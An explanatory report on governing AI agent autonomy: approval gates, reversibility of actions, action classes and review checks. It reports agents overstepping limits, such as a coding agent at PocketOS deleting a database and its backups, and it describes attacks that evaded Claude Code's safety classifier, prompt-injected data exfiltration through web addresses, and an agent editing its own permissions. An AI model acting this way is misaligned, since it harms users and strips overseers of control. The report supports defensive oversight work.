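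Human supervision helps in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents on web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for instance through misleading defaults. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent. But they also focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

### Fewer gates, or gates at better points

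The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. Suppose the support worker catches 5% of bad claims when all 300 need approval, but 17% when only the 30 riskiest do. These are the rates from the end and the beginning of Anthropic's sessions. The worker would then catch more bad claims in total with the shorter list, as long as it contains at least 30% of them. If six of the day's ten bad claims are on the list, the worker would catch about one a day on average instead of one every two days.

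That is still a poor result, so the retailer would also have to improve what the worker sees. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also treats reviewers' attention as a limited resource, and finds that more requests improve oversight only up to a point and then make it worse. But its reviewers were simulated, and nobody has yet fitted the curve to data from real people.

Another option is to have users approve the agent's plan instead of each action, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. Users review a plan once, before the agent has done the work, and they have opinions about what it covers. But many of the rejected plans were probably harmless ones that the user wanted to change, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch harmful plans. Anthropic has not tested how often people notice a dangerous step in a plan.

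A good plan also does not guarantee good actions. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, but an agent can depart from its plan when it meets an obstacle. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers combine joint planning with limits set beforehand, monitoring during the work and review afterwards. Plan approval is safer when combined with these other measures because it cannot catch departures from the plan on its own.

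An organisation can test whether an approval gate works at all by planting requests that are harmless but clearly wrong, as Hsu and colleagues propose. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large test of this kind, but an organisation needs far fewer cases to find out whether its reviewers are paying attention. Suppose it plants ten and requires a reviewer to catch at least five. A reviewer who catches 80% of bad requests would have less than a 1% chance of failing, and one who catches 13.6% would have less than a 1% chance of passing. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 80% from one who catches 70% would take several hundred cases.

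Planting cases may also improve attention, because reviewers who expect them have a reason to keep reading. Dissanayake and colleagues showed their programmers the results after the first three tasks. The programmers then fixed 51% of the hidden faults in the next three, up from 28%, though some of the improvement may have come from practice. The main weakness of planted cases is that they must be obviously wrong for the test to be fair, whereas a real error can look like good work. For example, a reviewer might catch every planted refund to a nonexistent customer and still approve the laptop claim.

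Automated review does not tire, and it can examine every action at little cost. In Claude Code, a classifier uses a fast filter to flag any action that might be dangerous, then reasons about the flagged actions in a slower step. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. But the classifier is itself a model, and attackers can study its weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built synthetic attacks to evade it, and 7% still succeeded after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

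Hossain and colleagues suggest that software block clear violations and send a person only the cases it can't decide, with a statement of what evidence is missing. This should give the person fewer and more interesting decisions. It could also address auto mode's main weakness, because only the user can answer questions such as "Did you mean the shared copy as well?" But Yan's second design sent people a shortlist that included all the overreach, and they approved nearly half of the overreach. When a model classifies an action as outside the request with high confidence, it is safer to block the action and make the user take a separate step to permit it. Nobody should be able to click to approve an action that should never happen, such as sending passwords to a stranger.

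### When no approval is safer than a weak one

An agent that acts without human approval can be safer than one that relies on an inattentive person. Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-designed system at T4, the top of their scale, with software limits and a tested safe state, may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable.

For example, suppose the refund agent accepts ten false claims of $900 in one day. If a worker has to approve each payment and catches 13.6% of the false claims, the retailer loses about $7,800 on average. If instead nobody approves payments, but the payment system rejects refunds above $100 and stops paying after $1,000 a day, the retailer can't lose more than $1,000 in refunds that day, however many false claims arrive. This is safer partly because the agent does less. The worker now has to settle the genuine large claims, but has more time for them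 without payments to approve.

The retailer could have both the limit and the worker, but an approval gate can make the limit seem unnecessary. Yan's participants reported high control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least. A manager who believes that a person checks every large refund may see little reason to pay for a limit, and may give the agent broader access than they otherwise would.

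Containment cannot replace approval when a harmful action is within the agent's limits. A cap on refunds does not stop the agent from emailing one customer's address to another, or from refusing honest claims. In the auditor example, the agent used a permitted tool to write to a permitted recipient. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file, and it reduced one test agent's harmful runs from 52 to 6 out of 120. But the monitor detected only 64% of this kind of violation when it received partial records, which are all that many organisations have.

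It also fails when an agent can do more than its stated limits allow. PocketOS's access token was meant for managing web domains, so anyone relying on that description would have thought the agent was well contained, but it was able to delete the database. Some work cannot be tightly limited. An agent that restructures a live database needs to be able to alter or delete most of its data, so limits strict enough to prevent disaster would also stop it from doing the job. Stopping is not always safe either, because an agent that halts partway through such a change may leave the database unusable.

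In those cases the organisation needs a reviewer who will notice problems. A reviewer can do this if the requests are few, the screen shows the full effect of each action, they know the work, and the organisation uses planted cases to check that they are reading. Removing that reviewer's approval step for efficiency would take away real protection. If a reviewer approves 97% of requests within a couple of seconds, removing the step might take away almost no protection, but it would still be a mistake before the software limits were in place.

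## Reversibility, consequence and the limit on full autonomy

At L5 nobody approves an action before it takes effect, so people can only find errors afterwards. If repair is the main protection, someone has to be able to repair each error, and the error must do little damage in the meantime. This reasoning supports limiting L5 to fully reversible, low-consequence work. Safin and Balta similarly argue that designers should limit what a more independent agent can affect, because people have fewer chances to correct it.

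The limit on full autonomy considers both reversibility and consequence because each covers risks the other misses. An engineer can reverse a bad change to a shop's website within an hour, but on the busiest day of the year the shop could lose more in that hour than its refund agent loses in a month. A rude email to one customer does little harm, but nobody can take it back, and an unsupervised agent could send thousands before anyone complains.

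### Undoing an action and undoing its effects

An agent's action can have either of two kinds of reversibility without the other. Action reversibility is whether someone can undo the technical change the agent made, for instance by restoring a deleted file. Consequence reversibility is whether someone can undo the effects of that change on people, money or information.

| What the agent did | Can someone undo the action? | Can someone undo the consequences? |
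|---|---|---|
| Deleted a customer record that has a backup | Yes, by restoring the backup | Usually, if nobody needed the record in the meantime |
| Sent an email to the wrong customer | Rarely, once it has arrived | Not once the customer has read it, though an apology may help |
| Published a faulty software package | Yes, by withdrawing it | Not on computers that already have it |
| Posted private data on a public website | Yes, by deleting the post | Not if anyone has copied the data |
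| Refused someone medical treatment or credit | Yes, by changing the decision | Not if the illness has progressed or the house has gone to another buyer |

The last three cases can do lasting harm, but an engineer who checks only the middle column would pass them. Withdrawing a package only stops new downloads. Everyone who has installed it must remove it themselves, and the publisher may not know who they are. If the package stole passwords, they must change those too. Changing a leaked password makes it useless, but a company can't change a customer's date of birth or diagnosis. A bank can correct a wrong credit decision in a minute, but the applicant may never learn there was an error to complain about.

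Some irreversible actions have effects that money can repair. The retailer can't make a dishonest customer return $40, but it can absorb the loss. If its agent wrongly refuses an honest customer, the retailer can pay the customer later and add something for the inconvenience. Compensation works less well for a breach of privacy, and hardly at all for a serious injury.

The limit therefore depends heavily on what "fully reversible" covers. If it covers only actions, an L5 agent could be allowed to refuse people medical treatment, because a clerk can change the recorded decision later. If it covers every effect, however small, almost nothing outside an isolated test environment qualifies, because even when a deleted record is restored, someone may have needed it while it was missing. A workable standard is that correcting an error must leave the people affected about where they would have been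 without it, at a cost the organisation can bear.

Human approval does not make an action easier to undo. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action that depends on the tool and how hard the action is to roll back in practice, regardless of who authorised it. They distinguish changes that are easy to undo, such as a pending case note that a caseworker can amend, from committed changes, such as a submitted filing that takes a formal cancellation or an appeal to reverse.

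### Repair before the harm becomes permanent

An error that someone could repair today may be permanent next month. Whether repair comes soon enough depends on three lengths of time:

- *D* is how long people take to detect the error.
- *R* is how long they take to repair it.
- *W* is how long it takes for the harm to become permanent.

The error is reversible in practice only if *D* + *R* is less than *W*.

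Suppose the retailer keeps each backup for 30 days, and its agent deletes a customer's warranty record by mistake. Nobody notices until the customer makes a claim 31 days later. By then the retailer has discarded the last backup that contained the record. The retailer could have restored the record if it had kept backups for 90 days or checked the agent's deletions every week.

An average detection time can hide this problem. If errors surface at a constant rate and take ten days on average, about 5% will surface after more than 30 days, when the records can no longer be restored. Out of 1,000 wrongful deletions, the retailer would permanently lose about 50 records.

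Detection is likely to be the weak point at L5. Complaints are a poor way to find errors, because people who are overpaid rarely report it and people who are wrongly denied money may give up. A log helps only if someone reads it in time. Philadelphia's police learned of the false murder tip from Anthropic's model after 81 days, long after a 30-day backup would have expired.

Repair can also be slow. Restoring one record takes minutes, but restoring 10,000 may take weeks if staff have edited many of them since the error, because the old copies would overwrite the new work. Late detection can lengthen the repair by giving staff more time to make such edits.

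An agent can even erase the backups needed to repair the damage it causes, as the coding agent at PocketOS did when it deleted the volume-level backups along with the database. Backups protect against an agent's mistakes only if the agent cannot access them.

Designers can sometimes give people more time to stop or reverse an agent's action. The retailer could hold outgoing emails for an hour, or pay refunds as store credit that it can cancel until the customer spends it. Safin and Balta recommend a related tactic, write staging, in which the agent writes to a draft or pending record before the official record changes. They argue that this lowers the risk and may justify more autonomy.

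A delay is useful only if something checks the work during it. Otherwise the customer receives the wrong email an hour later. A program could do the check without a person, for example by comparing the held refunds with the courier's delivery records and cancelling any that conflict.

### Twelve classes of action

Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard the actions are to reverse. They label the classes A1 to A12, but the table uses plain numbers because ExxonMobil's autonomy levels have similar labels.

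| Class | Action | Example | Reversibility, as Hsu and colleagues rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read or retrieve | Search a policy | Not applicable |
| 2 | Analyse or compute | Run a simulation | Not applicable |
| 3 | Draft for a person | Write a memo or some code | Fully reversible |
| 4 | Recommend or route | Put cases in order of priority | Fully reversible |
| 5 | Write to internal systems | Add a case note | Reversible |
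| 6 | Commit a change internally | Merge code or close a case | Semi-reversible |
| 7 | Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| 8 | Make a bounded transaction | Block a card | Partially reversible |
| 9 | Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| 10 | File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| 11 | Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and amplifies risk |
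| 12 | Delegate or create agents | Give another agent credentials | Amplifies risk |

Drafts, recommendations and internal notes fit best within the limit. Most external messages, payments, regulatory filings and permission changes fall outside it. An L5 agent could draft replies to the retailer's customers overnight, but a person would have to send them.

Some actions are reversible only under certain conditions. Closing a complaint is reversible if staff can reopen it before a legal deadline passes. A trade is reversible during its cancellation window, but this helps only if a person or system notices the mistake in time.

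The class is a starting point, because some ratings reflect whether the action can be undone more than whether its consequences can. Routing counts as fully reversible, since staff can always move a message to the right queue. But if an agent files a report of a gas leak under "billing" on Friday evening, moving it on Monday may be too late.

The rating for permissions seems to be based on later consequences. Restoring a permission may take seconds, but someone could use the extra access in the meantime to copy data or create another account. That would explain why Hsu and colleagues call such changes irreversible. Creating another agent is similar, because the harm depends on what the new agent does before anyone stops it.

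### Why reading can be dangerous

Hsu and colleagues give no reversibility rating for reading a database, because reading changes nothing that would need to be rolled back. They note in a footnote that their profile does not cover data leakage or theft through security flaws, which may be the main dangers when an agent can read sensitive data.

An agent that has read a patient's file can pass on the contents through any tool that sends information out, including one that fetches web pages, because a web address can carry data. Instructions hidden in a document could tell the agent to open a page whose address includes the patient's name and diagnosis, and whoever runs the website would receive both. A reviewer could miss this risk because the agent's permissions might show only read access.

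Reading data can also cause harm without a leak. If an agent opens a celebrity's medical file for no valid reason, the hospital may have breached the patient's privacy, even if the information never leaves its systems and the agent's copy is deleted.

Safin and Balta consider high autonomy viable for read-only agents, even under strict compliance rules. Their example is an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, while a supervisor reads them and watches for exceptions. The briefings might be wrong, but the agent reads public documents, so it has no confidential data to leak. The same agent would be much riskier if it read patient files and also had access to the web. Read-only work fits the limit well when the data are public, or when the agent cannot send them to anyone who should not have them.

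### What counts as low consequence

To judge the consequences of an agent's errors, an organisation has to consider how severe a single error is, how many people the errors affect, how often the agent acts, and whether its errors tend to happen together. A reviewer who looks at one action at a time will probably miss the last two.

Suppose the retailer uses an L5 agent to award loyalty points. The agent makes 10,000 awards a day and gets 1% of them wrong, and each error costs the retailer $2. That is 100 errors and $200 a day. If the retailer takes 30 days to notice, it loses $6,000, so it is deciding whether it can accept that total, not just a single $2 error. If it checked a sample every week, it could limit the loss to about $1,400 before correcting the fault.

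These errors might be permanent even though the retailer could reverse them. If an employee who costs $30 an hour takes six minutes to correct an award, each correction costs $3 and recovers $2. It would make sense for the retailer to leave the errors alone unless it could correct them in bulk.

The total also may not show who loses money. If the agent awards too few points instead of too many, 3,000 customers each lose $2 and the retailer gains. Few would complain about such a small sum, and the error would never appear as a loss in the retailer's accounts. If the agent handled prescriptions instead of points, 3,000 errors would clearly be unacceptable, however little each one cost the pharmacy.

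The $6,000 figure is reliable only if errors are independent. If the agent is normally perfect but on one day in 100 a fault makes every award wrong by $2, the error rate still averages 1% and the loss still averages $200 a day. But in any 30 days there is about a 26% chance of at least one day that costs $20,000, and a 74% chance of no errors at all, in which case a month's trial would not reveal the fault.

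Correlated errors can at least be easier to notice. A sudden $20,000 jump in the day's points would stand out, while a steady 1% error rate might look normal for years. But if nobody was watching the total and the fault lasted a week, it would cost $140,000.

Failures can also be correlated across agents. Hsu and colleagues warn that when many agents share a platform, a compromised tool or an overly broad credential template can affect all of them at once. Each agent might look low-consequence on its own, so a reviewer needs to add up the losses from every agent that depends on the same tool or template.

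If consequences are low enough, requiring reversibility as well can be excessive. Suppose an agent may give unhappy customers $5 vouchers that the shop cannot cancel, and software limits it to 20 a day. The shop can't lose more than $100 a day, so prohibiting this at L5 would gain very little.

People misjudge consequences, and reversibility protects them when they do, which is one reason to keep both requirements. A software cap gives similar protection for money, but information is much harder to cap because one message can contain a whole customer database. The reversibility requirement is therefore easier to defend for agents that handle private information than for agents that make small, capped payments.

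### What the frameworks allow at the top level

Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but describe two situations that could justify it. One is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world, which fits the limit closely. The other is work where human involvement demonstrably makes the result worse, perhaps because the information is too complex for a person to understand. That justification does not depend on reversibility, so it could support an L5 agent whose mistakes nobody can undo.

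Reavis rules out, for businesses today, Level 5 on the Cloud Security Alliance's scale, calling it "a research question, not a deployment option". He thinks the controls to run it safely do not exist yet. Below that level, he suggests matching controls to the type of action. For payments, people might approve each transaction at Level 1, limit batch sizes at Level 2, and limit amounts and vendors at Level 3.

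Reavis also asks whether any AI should have Level 4 autonomy over financial transactions, physical systems or operations that could cause irreversible harm. He comes close to proposing a limit but leaves each organisation to decide based on its tolerance for risk.

In ExxonMobil's framework, reversibility is one way an action can qualify for A3, a level in the middle of the scale. Zheng and colleagues stress that reversibility depends on the application. Commands to an industrial chemical process do not count as reversible, but a coding agent's commit to a source-control repository can, because the repository keeps the earlier version.

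From A4 upwards, an agent may take irreversible actions, and A5 explicitly operates without "routine reversibility". This is almost the opposite of the limit, because the agent gains freedom to act irreversibly as its autonomy rises. In return, Zheng and colleagues require much stronger justification and safeguards, and hold the organisation accountable for the results.

Accountability gives the organisation a reason to write a careful policy and settles who must answer when something goes wrong, but it does not repair the damage. A company that accepts responsibility for a chemical release, for example, still cannot reverse the release.

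Hsu and colleagues allow T4 for real-time card-fraud decisions, relying on enforced rules and a tested safe state. They want evidence of how the system handles failures, including halting dangerous actions, limiting damage, rolling back changes and recovering. But they require a safe state only "to the extent possible", and some of the system's ordinary decisions are hard to reverse. Blocking a card is partially reversible, but the money may be unrecoverable if the system approves a fraudulent payment.

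The safe state is also limited to failures that the system detects, such as a lost connection to the customer database. If the fraud model declines a genuine payment with high confidence, nothing triggers the safe state and the model keeps running. The bank needs to find those errors in other ways and keep their total cost down.

The limit is therefore one position among several. Its supporters rely on repair after an error, ExxonMobil on policy and accountability, and Hsu and colleagues on enforced boundaries and planned responses to failure. An organisation can combine these protections, but it should identify which one would stop or reverse a particular harm.

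### Driverless cars as a test of the limit

Driverless cars would fail both conditions. Nobody approves each turn, and a crash can kill someone, which is irreversible. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, nevertheless runs them in US cities, and its record is now long enough to compare with that of human drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied roughly 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over 50 million miles, those rates amount to about 64 crashes instead of 203.

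Waymo's own analysis covers more driving and focuses on injuries. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. The difference was larger for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. The company puts the overall reduction at 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Together, these figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,026.

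Waymo claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes, the ones closest to irreversible harm, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The company has an interest in these figures, and Loupia cautions that they depend on the method, but the insurers' study also found a large reduction in crashes.

If the figures are roughly right, applying the limit to these cars would probably have led to more injuries. People would have made many of the same journeys with human drivers, whose crashes are just as irreversible. This is a serious objection to the limit as a universal rule, because the limit depends on whether someone can repair an agent's errors, regardless of how many errors the alternative would make.

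On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) describes the two incidents behind the order. Three cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, putting workers at risk, and another car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were creating a blockade on Interstate 280.

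Waymo had already paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars responded to construction zones. The DMV said the latest construction-zone incident happened despite earlier restrictions and fixes. Waymo said neither incident caused an injury or a collision, so a crash count would have missed both.

An excellent average can therefore hide a dangerous weakness in particular conditions. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, so most of the 271 million miles probably came from other roads. Results may also vary by city. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the overall record.

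The DMV let Waymo's driverless cars continue on city streets, and the company can return to California's freeways if it provides enough evidence that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo paused freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. Both accepted some driverless operation even though crashes can't be reversed, but they treated evidence about freeways as necessary for driving on freeways, whatever the record on other roads.

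### Whether strong evidence can replace reversibility

Waymo's city driving suggests that strong evidence can sometimes replace reversibility. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) makes the related argument that demonstrated reliability, alignment and operational safety should determine when an agent gains more autonomy. But few agents are likely to have evidence as good as Waymo's.

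The amount of evidence has to match the worst likely harm. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so about three deaths would be typical over the 271 million miles in Waymo's record. That record is long enough to compare injury rates but still too short to measure the risk of death precisely. The retailer has far less evidence. At 300 claims a day, its refund agent would take 100 days to handle 30,000 claims, and it would have to handle all of them without a mistake to support an error rate of no more than 0.01%.

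People also need to know when the agent has made a mistake. A crash with injuries is hard to miss, but a refund to a dishonest customer may never be recognized as a mistake. Card-fraud screening falls in between. Cardholders often report fraudulent payments that the bank approved, but a customer whose genuine payment is declined may just use another card. The bank would therefore undercount wrongly declined payments unless it looked for them.

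Evidence can become outdated before the organisation has enough of it. For example, the vendor might replace the refund agent's model on day 60 of its 100-day trial. Hsu and colleagues would ordinarily void a profile after a model change that could alter the tested behaviour. A retailer that rents a model from a vendor may not control when the model is updated, as Waymo does with its own software.

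Collecting evidence about irreversible actions is also risky, because someone has to let the agent act. Waymo does this in stages, starting with closed-course trials and moving to phased testing on public roads, as Paoletto (2026) explains in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The retailer could similarly have its agent propose refunds while staff continue to decide them, then compare its proposals with their decisions.

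That comparison is only as reliable as the staff's decisions, and inattentive staff would approve most of the agent's mistakes. The retailer would need someone to thoroughly investigate a random sample of claims, including those that both the agent and the staff approved.

An organisation that can detect and undo an error in time can recover even from a failure that nobody predicted. Evidence from tests and past results, however good, does not give the same protection, because it is most informative about conditions like those it came from. An organisation that relies on such evidence for irreversible work therefore also needs a limit on the total loss, and someone who can withdraw the agent's permission when a new weakness appears.

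An L5 refund agent with a $100 cap and a low daily limit could reasonably qualify for an exception after a well-checked trial. An L5 agent that can send customers' records to outsiders is a much worse candidate, because one message could release the entire database and no trial of practical length could show that such messages are rare enough.

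## What a governance review should check

At L4, a support worker who hears that a courier has lost a van can treat that week's "never arrived" claims more generously. At L5, nobody makes such adjustments while the agent works, so the retailer has to anticipate the lost van and write a rule for it, or accept that the agent will handle those claims badly. In a governance review, people make these judgments in advance instead of during the work.

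The source of errors also changes as autonomy increases. When nobody approves individual steps, as at A4 on ExxonMobil's scale, Zheng and colleagues expect failures to come more often from design or specification than from execution. At A5, they attribute failures to governance, policy design or accountability.

Suppose the retailer's policy is to refund any item under $100 that a customer reports as damaged within 30 days. A fraud ring submits 500 claims with photos of the same broken kettle, and the agent pays them all. The agent would pass any test of whether it follows the policy. Reviewers therefore need to ask what would happen if the agent followed the policy exactly.

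The case for a review rests more on argument than on measurement. Hsu and colleagues say it is still an open question which of their measures best predict real incidents. But some past incidents look preventable. At PocketOS, anyone who had tried the access token's permissions in a test copy might have discovered that it could delete the database.

### A claim that can fail a test

Reviewers need a precise statement to approve or reject. The testable claim in each of Hsu and colleagues' profiles, which they call a bounded claim, is that the agent functions reliably within a stated scope. They write the scope of a deployment *D* as

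*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

*T* is the autonomy tier. *O* is the setting, including the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the permitted and prohibited actions, and *C* is the set of controls around the agent. Having two lists of actions makes it clear when an action is on neither and someone has to decide whether to permit it.

"Our refund agent is safe and accurate" is no use to a reviewer, because its supporters can blame any bad result on unusual circumstances. Each part of a bounded claim can turn out to be false:

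- The setting is wrong if the agent keeps working on a case that lies outside it.
- The list of actions is wrong if the agent's credentials allow anything else, even if the agent has never done it.
- The controls are wrong if one of them exists in the documentation but not in the running system.
- The level is wrong if people play a different part from the one stated. A trial at L5 would fail in this way if staff kept quietly correcting the agent's work, because the results would depend on help that the claim leaves out.

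One example from Hsu and colleagues is an agent that investigates a bank's money-laundering alerts and recommends what to do. The claim covers two patterns, rapid movement of funds and structuring (splitting up deposits to avoid a reporting threshold). It excludes terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, trade-based laundering and other jurisdictions. The claim is this narrow even though an analyst approves every recommendation, so a claim of full autonomy should be at least as narrow.

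A claim can also be too narrow. If the retailer tests its agent only on undisputed cases with clear photos, the agent may pass easily but encounter very few such cases in deployment. Reviewers should ask what share of the agent's real work the claim covers.

### Twelve checks

The checks are ordered roughly from least to most work. There is little point in spending weeks measuring an agent's accuracy if L4 would be enough, or if the agent's credentials are wrong.

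| Check | Question | Acceptable evidence | Finding that should stop approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for full autonomy | What does the organisation gain over L4? | A comparison with the same agent at L4 | L4 does the job at an acceptable cost |
| Actual permissions | What can the agent reach with its live credentials? | A full list of tools, and attempts to use them for prohibited actions | A prohibited action works, or nobody can list the tools |
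| Reversibility and worst case | How much harm could the agent do before someone stops it? | A calculation from enforced limits, and a rehearsed repair | The harm is more than the organisation or the people affected could recover from |
| Reliability | How often does the agent fail on the work it will really do? | Tests on a fresh sample of real cases with checked answers | The error rate could plausibly exceed the limit set beforehand |
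| Behaviour outside the boundary | Does the agent stop when a case is not its job? | Tests on cases near and beyond the boundary | The agent carries on |
| Manipulated inputs | Can a customer, document or web page take control of it? | Attacks by people who know its design | An attack achieves a prohibited result |
| Monitoring and detection time | How long does an error go unnoticed? | Planted errors, timed until a person notices | Detection and repair take longer than the harm takes to become permanent |
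| Stop control, rollback and safe state | Does the agent stop cleanly, on command and by itself? | Drills in the middle of a task | Work continues, or a half-finished action cannot be repaired |
| Limits the agent cannot change | Which limits hold if the model ignores its instructions? | Attempts to exceed and edit them with the agent's credentials | An essential limit exists only in the prompt, or the agent can edit it |
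| Logs | Can an outsider work out what happened? | Reconstruction of sample decisions from the log alone | Records are missing, or the agent can alter them |
| Affected third parties | Who suffers from errors, and can they get a person to put them right? | Error rates by group, and a tested route of appeal | People cannot discover or challenge a harmful error |
| Named owner | Who answers for the agent? | Signed acceptance by someone able to switch it off | There is no such person |

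### Need, permissions and the worst case

Checking whether the agent needs full autonomy can settle the question early. If an L4 agent refers six claims a day to a worker, who spends two minutes on each, moving to L5 saves 12 minutes a day. The gain is much larger if decisions must be made in milliseconds or if work arrives overnight when nobody is on duty.

Full autonomy also needs more evidence, which takes more work to gather. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output, but they consider it unacceptable for autonomous use.

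To check permissions, someone should try each prohibited action in a copy of the live system, using the agent's own credentials. Hsu and colleagues label every entry in a profile by its type of evidence: measured, read from the configuration, taken from a document, attested by the owner, or absent. For permissions at L5, only measured evidence is good enough, because credentials often turn out to be broader than anyone thought.

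Companies with a mix of old systems may struggle to list every tool an agent can use. Hsu and colleagues would scrutinize such a deployment closely, whatever its tier. At L5 a missing list should stop approval, because nobody can calculate the worst case for tools they don't know about. The most dependable control is to leave a tool out, since an agent without an email tool cannot email one customer's address to another.

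A review should calculate the worst case from the limits that software enforces, not from how the agent usually behaves. If the payment system caps each refund at $100 but sets no daily total, an agent that can pay one refund every ten seconds could pay out $36,000 an hour, or about half a million dollars over a 14-hour night. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), is worried about this kind of exposure. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), its main concern is agents that go beyond giving information and start moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions "at speed and scale".

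### Reliability, boundaries and attacks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Some of the tasks came from a customer-service simulation in which agents issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. The researchers ran each task five times, rephrased the instructions in five ways, and made tools fail at random.

Agents that could complete a task often did not complete it on every run, even under identical conditions. They handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same instruction was worded differently, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". In the customer-service tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models tested broke the rules much less often, and severe violations were rare. Models have changed since the study, so the retailer should use it to decide what to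 measure and then test its own agent.

The study's consistency measure is particularly useful for a decision about L5. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Suppose two agents both have an 80% success rate. One always fails the same fifth of the tasks, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds 80% of the time on every task, so its consistency is 0.36. The consistent agent is a much better candidate for full autonomy, because the retailer can avoid giving it the tasks it fails.

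Tests of the boundary should focus on cases close to it. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a market research agent that should refuse an instruction about a margin call (a demand that an investor put up more money). For the refund agent, testers might use a $101 claim, or a $40 claim for a kettle that also scalded the customer. They also need to include ordinary claims that look similar, or an agent could pass by refusing everything.

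Rabanser and colleagues did not test attacks, so a high score on their measures is not evidence that an agent can resist them. The review should include attacks by testers who know how the agent works and keep adjusting their attempts, as a real attacker would. If an attack gets the agent to pay a stranger, the review should withhold approval, while a rude reply is a fault to fix.

### Detection, stopping and limits

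The simplest way to measure detection time is to plant errors and record how long staff take to find them. If staff find a planted overpayment the next morning but never find a planted refusal, the retailer has learned which errors its monitoring misses.

Someone should test the stop control while the agent is busy, by pressing the switch and counting the actions the agent takes afterward. An agent that acts once a second will take another 60 actions if the switch takes a minute to work. The test should also cover queued payments, scheduled jobs and any other agents doing work that this agent delegated. To test the safe state, someone can cut the connection to the order database halfway through a refund. The agent should halt by itself, and the customer should not receive the money twice when the connection returns.

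*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. At L5, neither a prompt instruction nor a software limit the agent can edit is enough. A coding agent that can write to the file listing its own permissions might give itself a new permission to finish its task.

For each action, the log should record the input, the tool call, the model version and the version of the policy in force. The agent must not be able to change these records, and its own summary is a poor substitute for them. A good test of the log is to give 20 random entries to someone who has never worked with the agent and ask them to explain each decision.

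### The people affected and the owner

Hsu and colleagues' profile covers operational reliability and leaves fairness, explainability and consumer compliance to other frameworks, so an agent could have an excellent profile and still treat some customers badly. An agent that gets 1% of claims wrong overall might get 5.5% wrong for the 10% of customers who write in a second language and 0.5% wrong for everyone else. Reviewers will see this only if they break down errors by group. They should also follow the appeal route themselves, starting from a refusal letter, and see whether a person answers.

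The owner has to be someone in the organisation that runs the agent. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's reminder that firms' obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, so a UK financial firm can't pass them to its software vendor. The owner also needs to know about the agent before being asked to sign for it, and to have the power to switch it off and the budget to repair what it breaks.

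### Why a good average cannot offset a failed floor

Several of the checks work best as floors, which are minimum results the agent must reach however well it scores elsewhere. Reviewers should set them before testing begins. In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, one failed safety floor blocks a profile even if average performance is high. The floors for their anti-money-laundering agent include making no attempt to contact a customer and putting no invented facts in a report.

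An average safety score can hide the failures that matter most at L5. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, which ranges from 0.25 (low) to 1 (high). An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25), the same as an agent that commits a high-severity one in 1% of tasks (1 − 0.01 × 1). The retailer could accept the first agent if its violations are clumsy emails, but not an agent that exposes customer records once in every 100 tasks. The researchers recognise this problem, leave safety out of their overall reliability score, and treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint.

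A floor such as "no prohibited attempts" should specify the number of test runs, because otherwise a team can improve its chances of passing by testing less. An agent that attempts a prohibited action in 0.1% of runs has about a 90% chance of completing 100 runs without an attempt, but only about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without one.

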